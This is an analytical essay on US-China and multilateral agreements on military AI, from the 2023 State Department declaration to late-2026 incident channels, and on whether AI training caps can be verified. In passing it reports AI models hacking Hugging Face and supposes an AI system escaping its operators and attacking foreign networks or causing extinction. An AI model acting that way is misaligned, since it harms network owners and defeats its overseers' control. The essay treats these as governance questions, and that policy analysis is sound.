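The US State Department presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a conference in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Under the revised text, senior officials should oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, and lawyers should review new systems under the laws of war. Armed forces should train the people who use the systems, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

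The declaration bans no weapons and resembles rules the Pentagon already had, such as a January 2023 directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Washington therefore gave up very little, although some other governments may have had to write such rules for the first time. Endorsing states also agreed to publish information about how they were carrying out the measures. An outsider can check whether a government has published a policy, but not whether its army tested a targeting program before using it.

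The February version included a sentence asking states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States left that sentence out of the November revision.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping returned to the subject when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, calls the statement brief, non-binding and easy to dismiss as diplomatic choreography, but treats it as a foundation for further agreements.

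The Lima wording is narrower than the sentence the Americans had dropped. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work that informs it, so software may still interpret radar signals and advise a president who has only minutes to respond. Two months earlier, at a military AI summit in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a declaration that used the wider wording.

The Lima statement repeated existing US policy, since the country's 2022 nuclear review already required a human "in the loop". Neither president had an obvious reason to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so the gain from cheating ($G$ in the first section) was close to zero. It could rise if a government came to fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a response. If that government then automated part of its launch system, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because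 nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

### The declaration the two largest powers did not sign

In February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for another summit on military AI. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed a declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign.

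The signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons. They also encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They encouraged sharing information about national oversight only where this was consistent with national security, which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

These principles were close to the ones the United States had promoted in 2023, so their content probably doesn't explain why it didn't join. Several delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries advance.

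The fear Brekelmans described concerns $f$, which is what a signer gives up by keeping its own promise. But the declaration required signers to give up hardly anything, and the two countries with the most advanced AI still did not sign. A government may refuse even a promise that requires little of it because it expects critics to cite the promise later, when the government wants to do something the promise discourages.

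### What the two presidents agreed in Beijing

Press reports disagreed about what President Donald Trump and Xi achieved on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing.

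The official statements support Stan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and two new boards on trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not refer to a signed document or a protocol, so the result of the meeting was a spoken agreement to talk.

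Even that partly revived an earlier arrangement. Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces the government dialogue to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not go on to hold regular talks.

China had new reasons to want talks in 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee points to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would deny China such models while its own telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to hacking with them. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Beijing also sees a chance to leap ahead with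 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Bessent's protocol could have been the most demanding of these promises, because a strict version would have required China to restrict the release of freely downloadable models. Chinese companies publish many of their best models this way, and a government cannot keep a model from criminals once anyone can download it. China's official list of results from the next summit did not include the protocol.

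### The dialogue and the incident channel

The promised talks began in September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described the talks as the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

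In public, Trump seemed to want no new arrangement. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should always remain under human control.

The governments nevertheless announced two arrangements when the visit ended. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), they would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. They would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred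 name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on that term, although the Chinese statement still used "AI".

Matching statements are stronger evidence of an agreement than either government's account of a private conversation. But neither government's published sentence on the channel defines an incident, names the officials who would use the channel, or sets a deadline for a warning. There was also no provision for verification, although a year earlier Trump had proposed using AI to verify the germ weapons ban.

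A case from that summer shows how much the wording leaves open. Roytburg writes that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. American officials could treat this as a matter for two companies and the police, or as the kind of event that Beijing should hear about.

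The China Focus essay argues that a notification channel would be self-enforcing, because neither government benefits from a catastrophic AI failure in the other's country. This is true of some accidents. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked foreign networks, their government might want to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But a government may also want to hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet Union did after anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk.

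A simple calculation shows which incidents a government would probably report. Suppose that it sends a warning if

$$mM > e$$

where $m$ is the chance that the other country notices the incident and mistakes it for an attack, $M$ is the harm from that mistake, and $e$ is the cost of admitting the failure. Assume that a warning prevents the mistake. With invented values of 50 for $M$ and 8 for $e$, an incident that spreads abroad, with $m$ at 0.3, gives an expected harm of 15, so the government reports it. If the incident stays inside a laboratory and $m$ is only 0.02, the expected harm is 1, and the government says nothing.

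The channel is most useful for explaining events that the other side might see anyway. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would reveal little about hidden work. Each government can see whether the other sends warnings and answers questions, but the public will know only if one of them discloses the exchange.

Governments can also ignore a channel when they are angry. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Washington summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to agree on a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might help with incidents involving weapons, since the AI dialogue had begun in talks led by trade and finance officials.

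ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit and called the Chinese statement "light on details". But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

There is some early evidence that the governments followed through. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. He may have meant the exchange they had promised for November or the arrangement announced in September. By early December neither government had publicly reported using the incident channel. It may not have been working yet, nothing may have happened that either government considered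 worth reporting, or they may have used it in private.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. The Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes three versions of it. In Bessent's words:

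- humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be quite different promises. The first covers every military decision, which could include which target a drone attacks or when a missile defence system fires. The other two cover only major actions. An army could keep the narrowest version by having one general approve an invasion and then letting software select every target.

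"Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. A person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. But the Shenzhen promise covers conventional as well as nuclear war, so it could matter much more often.

Neither government has published a text, and no known Chinese statement confirms any of Bessent's versions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi had already endorsed human control of AI in general terms in Washington. But it would be difficult to accuse China of breaking the agreement, because Beijing could reply that Xi had never accepted Bessent's wording. When Washington accused China of stealing trade secrets, it could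 at least quote a published promise.

A breach would also be hard to detect. The same drone can wait for its operator's approval or choose its own target, depending on a software setting that an outside observer cannot see. The Shenzhen promise restricts use, but the forbidden part of that use happens inside a computer. A captured weapon, a leaked order or attacks too fast for human approval might reveal a violation.

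Companies that supply military AI could provide a check from within, because their engineers know what the software can do and their contracts can restrict its use. But the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on certain guarantees about military use, according to China Focus. If suppliers lose contracts for setting limits, fewer will set them, and $n$, the penalty a government faces at home for cheating, will stay low. Chinese companies that depend on the state are even less likely to refuse its army.

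### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They did not set deadlines or agree on how much risk would be too much. France had used the same name in 2018 for a declaration on cyberspace, which also invited companies to sign alongside governments.

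Involving companies is practical because they own most of the leading models and can let testers in without waiting for a law. Outside testing would also let other people check, when a signatory releases a powerful model, who tested it, what access the testers had and whether they were free to publish their findings. A company could still skip the tests without clearly breaking its promise, since it can decide that they were not appropriate.

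Shared alerts would work better if the signatories agreed on what counts as serious. Some incidents become public through victims or security researchers, and the other signatories could then see whether the company responsible had sent an alert. An accident that stayed inside a company could remain hidden, just as it could under the channel between the United States and China.

### The frameworks that do not exist yet

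On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported that he wanted independent oversight to support it. Such a framework would go further than the Paris Call or anything the United States and China have promised each other, but Guterres cannot impose it on governments.

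The United States and China, the two governments whose cooperation matters most, have given him little encouragement. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China prefers to build its own coalition, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

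The negotiators would also face a dispute over access to technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. Developing countries made a similar argument about biological equipment during the talks on germ weapons in the 1990s, and it helped to block agreement on inspections.

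On 30 November, a week after Guterres's appeal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

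The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there would reach governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. It may also be weak. The G20's 2015 promise on commercial hacking included no way to check compliance. Nearly every government can accept the principle that humans should control AI, but disclosure and independent checks would require some to change what they do.

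### What the promises would cost

Almost none of these promises would make a signatory give up a capability it wants. The American declaration of 2023 and the Lima statement largely restated what the United States already did, and the narrowest version of the Shenzhen agreement probably describes how every modern army starts a war. Governments could keep all three promises and still build more powerful models, use AI for hacking, and deploy weapons that find their own targets.

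The incident channel and outside testing would require new work, but their main drawbacks are embarrassment and some loss of secrecy. They would also leave more evidence than a promise of human control, which gives outsiders almost nothing to observe. A government can notice an unanswered message, and a tester can report that a company refused access.

Washington has relied on means other than agreements for the restraints it cares most about. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI. In the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. An official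 who thinks this way is unlikely to relax his country's defences because of a promise from Beijing, so the risk of false assurance in Washington is small for now.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text of the Shenzhen agreement would show which of Bessent's three versions Xi had accepted. An agreed list of reportable incidents would also let each government tell when the other had failed to report one.

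## The dispute over AI limits that cannot be checked (2025 to 2026)

The promises of 2026 leave the United States and China free to build ever more powerful AI models. But that September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

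That reason would be much weaker if Washington could see whether China had paused. Nobody can be sure of that yet, so people who argue about AI limits also disagree about whether an unverifiable promise is worth anything. Many of them cite the same few treaties.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The institute welcomed talks, a crisis hotline and voluntary norms but opposed any signed limit. It feared that talks would gradually lead to rules that honest countries kept and others broke.

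The R Street Institute drew warnings from two earlier treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. When Japan pulled out in 1934, the others had spent over a decade planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. The institute thinks an AI treaty would be prone to both problems because AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. A model's parameter count (the number of values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and research that obeyed a treaty would look the same as research that broke it.

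*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is harsher. Michaela Dodge is the arms control sceptic from the first section, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They expect American courts would hold American firms to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it.

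This legal argument is strongest against a treaty that Congress turns into binding rules for companies, and much weaker against a political commitment, which no American court would enforce.

Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled people. They think strict controls could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years. They admit the current controls have gaps. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities trying to rent such chips through cloud services.

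Their remedy is in tension with their case against verification. They write that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote that part of the article.) But export controls, like verification, depend on finding out where the chips went. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it already has part of what it would need to check a limit on their use.

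In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander oppose an arms control deal because the two governments trust each other too little. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models and preventing misuse. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, China's freely downloadable models and Chinese access to American models.

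They read the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons the same way. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and each would have kept the policy anyway. If so, the statement restrained neither government, and its value was that each learned what the other intended.

### Agreements that depend on checking

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training any model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval for training with more than $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together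 cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, the rate the draft cites, then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many calculations at the start.

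Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They don't expect the agreement to rest on trust, since each power would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also don't think it would be enough for one country to act alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

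A report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asks which AI agreements the parties could check at the time of writing in 2025, and which they could check after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
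| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues write that an agreement is unlikely to have much effect on what states do if nobody can detect a breach. They single out cyber weapons as a particularly hard case.

A verifiable cap would still need China's consent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) thinks Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get one that binds both countries. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that China wants limits because it is behind. A cap that both sides honoured would freeze the American lead, so China would have reason to sign only if it expected to cheat or got something in return.

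### Whether the old treaties are good evidence

The R Street Institute writes that the germ weapons ban constrained the countries that obeyed it. But the United States and Britain had already given up their programmes, so the treaty didn't make them give up anything they still wanted. They did lose some readiness against Soviet weapons they knew little about.

The institute is right to fear a limit on AI training that cannot be checked, but its example understates the danger. A secret AI model would be far more useful than a secret store of anthrax, because its owner could use it every day to look for software flaws or speed up further research without admitting that it existed.

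Its naval example concerns a different problem, open withdrawal. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan gave formal notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. Its rivals had two years' warning, and the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a country openly leaving a training cap with its chips ready to run, which might give the others only months to respond.

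Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's rearmament in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. This is equally weak evidence about secrecy, because other governments knew about the rearmament and lacked the will to act.

Even if the germ weapons ban was a success, governments' willingness to accept it without inspections is almost no evidence of how they would treat a limit on a technology they badly want. Most governments thought germ weapons nearly useless, while the United States and China both see AI as a source of wealth and military power. Lamberth and Scharre illustrate the difference by comparing nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible, yet most states have given up chemical weapons, because chemical weapons are worth less to them.

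The comparison works better for promises that are easy to keep, such as human control of nuclear launch.

Lamberth and Scharre also cite cases of restraint without any agreement. The superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, and Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet on its own initiative in the First World War. In both cases an enemy could notice if the weapon appeared and answer in kind. A training run inside a data centre gives a rival much less to react to. Lamberth and Scharre themselves call the ability to verify an AI agreement essential to its long-term success.

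The Oxford claim that an agreement is ineffective if breaches cannot be detected has at least one large exception, the tactical nuclear withdrawals of 1991, but both governments wanted to get rid of those weapons. The claim is much more likely to hold for something both sides are competing to build.

### A treaty without the great powers

Wan, Tefera and colleagues read the record more hopefully in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that countries worried about autonomous weapons should stop waiting for the great powers and write their own treaty.

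Their model is the 2007 campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The participating states agreed on the goal before they negotiated, set themselves a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no country had a veto, and let campaigners take part. In the end 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues argue that using them now damages a user's reputation, which it did not do before.

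That stigma has not stopped countries at war. Stigma also depends on visible evidence, and cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that anyone can photograph. The essay's opening example shows how much harder this would be with AI. In February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The essay, citing an investigation by *Military Times*, gives the likely cause as outdated information in Maven, an AI targeting system, which officers trusted. If that is right, people were involved in the decision, and the strike would not have broken a rule that only required human involvement.

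Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states ban a whole class of weapons that outsiders can recognise, such as all small armed drones, rather than only "smart" weapons, which may look exactly like "dumb" ones. A breach would be visible in a photograph. But armies would have to give up weapons they consider harmless along with those that worry them, and few would do that now that small drones are so useful in war.

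### Four proposals compared

The first section estimated the value of signing an agreement as

$$V = (q_0 - q_1)H - q_1 a - f$$

As before, $q_0$ is the chance that a rival does the forbidden thing without a promise, $q_1$ is the chance that it does so with one, $H$ is the harm if it does, $a$ is the extra harm from a lowered guard, and $f$ is what the signer gives up. The figures below are invented and share one arbitrary scale. A second row for each proposal changes one assumption.

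| Proposal | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $H$ | $a$ | $f$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | 0.05 | 0.03 | 200 | 10 | 0 | +3.7 |
| The same, if the promise changes nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure | 0.20 | 0.15 | 60 | 5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| The same, if it also applies in wartime | 0.20 | 0.15 | 60 | 5 | 5 | −2.75 |
| Notification of AI incidents | 0.90 | 0.60 | 20 | 3 | 2 | +2.2 |
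| The same, if rivals report only what is already known | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20 | 3 | 2 | −2.4 |
| Cap on frontier training, unchecked | 1.00 | 0.60 | 50 | 100 | 20 | −60 |
| The same, with good verification | 1.00 | 0.10 | 50 | 100 | 20 | +15 |

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch does not require either side to give up anything it wants. A breach would probably stay hidden inside the command system, but a government that automated its launch decisions would respond faster but gain no lasting lead. Its rival would not relax much either, since no nuclear power would scrap its submarines or early-warning radar because of this promise. Even if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that the promise has no effect, a country loses almost nothing by signing it.

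If fear of a surprise attack made human control a real disadvantage, with an $f$ of, say, 5, $V$ in the first row would fall to −1.3. The promise is therefore weakest when states fear such an attack, which is when it would matter most.

A ban on AI-run attacks against power stations or hospitals would add little to the UN norm, which already covers them. Governments would give up little in peacetime, but their armed forces want the option in a war, so the second row is negative. The damage would be visible, but the victim would have to prove both who attacked and that AI ran the attack. An accused government could reply that a person was in charge. A ban on the attacks that did not mention AI would be simpler.

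A party that cheated could attack by surprise and perhaps gain an advantage in a short war, but the victim could then repair its systems and fix the weakness. The ban should not weaken defences much, because utilities would still need protection from criminals who attack the same targets. If utilities did cut their spending on defence and $a$ rose to 25, $V$ would be −1.75 even in peacetime.

For incident notification, the breach is staying silent, so $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the chances that a serious incident goes unexplained. A government that reports an incident loses some secrecy and suffers some embarrassment. If it stays silent, the other side can detect the breach only by learning of the incident in another way. Silence does not itself give the government a lead, although it may conceal the programme in which the accident happened.

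Officials may mistake silence on the channel for proof that nothing has gone wrong. If rivals report only what is already known, but the signer does not treat silence as reassurance, $a$ is 0 and the signer neither gains nor loses from the arrangement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, takes a similarly modest view of the channel Trump and Xi announced. Because it would not change the balance of power, Lonergan judges it as a confidence-building measure, by whether it reduces the risk of accidental escalation.

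Such a channel is harder to maintain than to announce. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modeling it on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They find that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, finds that few officials in either government have both authority and an understanding of advanced models. An urgent warning about a model could therefore reach someone who cannot judge it.

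Signers of a cap on frontier AI training would give up commercial profit, scientific progress and military advantage. Others might detect a breach, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that outsiders could detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out a hidden site with ten times as many.

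A cheat could also move quickly. If the American lead was about six months in 2025, a secret training run of similar length could erase it. It is uncertain whether a lead gained by cheating would last. If each model helps to build the next, a short lead might grow, and the side that kept the agreement might never catch up.

The greatest difference is in $a$. A country that gave up germ weapons could keep its vaccines and detectors, so it could honour the ban and still defend itself. Dodge and Hochberg write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. If they are right, a country that honours a training cap gives up its defence as well, and vigilance cannot fully make up for that. This is why the unchecked cap scores so badly in the table.

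A reader who shares MIRI's fear that any model above the cap might escape human control and kill everyone, whoever trained it, could set $H$ at 300. The unchecked cap would then be worth +40, even with a 60 percent chance that the rival cheats. The dispute about verification is therefore partly a dispute about how dangerous AI is. But if the rival would train the model whatever it had signed, $q_1$ is 1, the first term vanishes and $V$ is −120, so the cap isn't worth signing however large $H$ is.

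### Partial substitutes for verification

A government that cannot send inspectors can still gather intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite pictures, news reports, social media and the records of firms that supply data centres. Electricity use is another clue. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. That load would be conspicuous on a public grid, but they add that a reactor like those used on aircraft carriers might supply it secretly.

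Intelligence agencies can find a data centre more easily than they can learn what its computers are doing. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and espionage could give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres. Intelligence agencies may therefore find a hidden data centre but miss a forbidden run at a declared one.

Whistleblowers could fill some of that gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so investigators would know whom to interview. But a secret AI project might need less than a year, which leaves little time for someone to expose it. If an insider had a 3 percent chance of exposing the project in any month, the chance of exposure would be about 67 percent over three years but only about 17 percent over six months. As AI systems take over more of the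 research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

An expiry date limits how long an honest signer can be fooled. It suits a promise such as incident notification, where two years of unanswered messages would give a government good reason not to renew. The parties to a training cap would have to revise it regularly anyway, because a fixed limit on calculations becomes looser every year as methods improve. But with an expiry date, everyone would also know when the race will restart, and a rival could spend the intervening time collecting chips.

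Continued defence works best where it does not resemble the forbidden activity, as with network security. The Center for American Progress extends the idea to research on keeping AI under control. It wants the United States and China to publish such work, and argues that the United States might benefit even if only it published, because safer Chinese models would be less dangerous to Americans. A promise of this kind needs little verification, because the signer gains from keeping it even if the other side cheats.

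Under a training cap, an honest country could keep its chips and engineers so that it could resume quickly if it caught its rival cheating. Suppose this reduced $a$ from 100 to 20, and that spies and whistleblowers together lowered $q_1$ to 0.3. The cap would then be worth +9, even with inspection far from perfect. But the rival would keep its chips too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke their proposed agreement might therefore move fast, whereas it could need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone had dismantled their chips and factories. The cap is also worth +9 only if the honest country discovers the cheating in time to catch up.

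### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring may make an AI agreement harder to reach. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might collect data on a laboratory's chips, network traffic and power use. The same data could reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. AI makes this worse because better software can extract more from the same records, including those a rival stored years earlier.

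An inspected country that fears espionage releases less data. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the resulting doubt about compliance to demand stronger proof. Providing it requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. In the nuclear test ban talks, opponents argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain how easily a country could do it, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

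Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security can change over time. In Daley's account, progress in AI keeps changing how much a given level of access reveals, so a bargain that was acceptable when the parties signed it may not stay acceptable.

The problem would ease if monitors could learn only the fact they needed. Nuclear inspectors sometimes could. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 INF Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that could show in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

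A limit on training is easier to check because it concerns how much computing a country did. Harack and colleagues propose that rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, which would test encrypted records of each side's computing and report only whether each side had obeyed the rules. They think such a system could work within a few years, although parts of it need much more research. Daley thinks no one has shown that any monitoring could keep secrets safe from a determined state.

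Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which each country declares its largest training runs beforehand and lets the other monitor them, but may still build what it likes. That freedom would make $f$ much smaller than under a cap and let an honest signer keep developing its own models as a defence. But the bargain appeals only to governments that think a short lead will not last, because a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have a strong reason to hide it.

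Researchers can start on the technical work before governments agree on anything. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western scholars published in November, finds that the available methods are at very different stages of maturity and calls for more testing. Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods of detecting nuclear explosions before the 1996 test ban treaty adopted them. That work took two decades, but the kind of explosion to be detected stayed the same throughout, which may not be true of AI systems.
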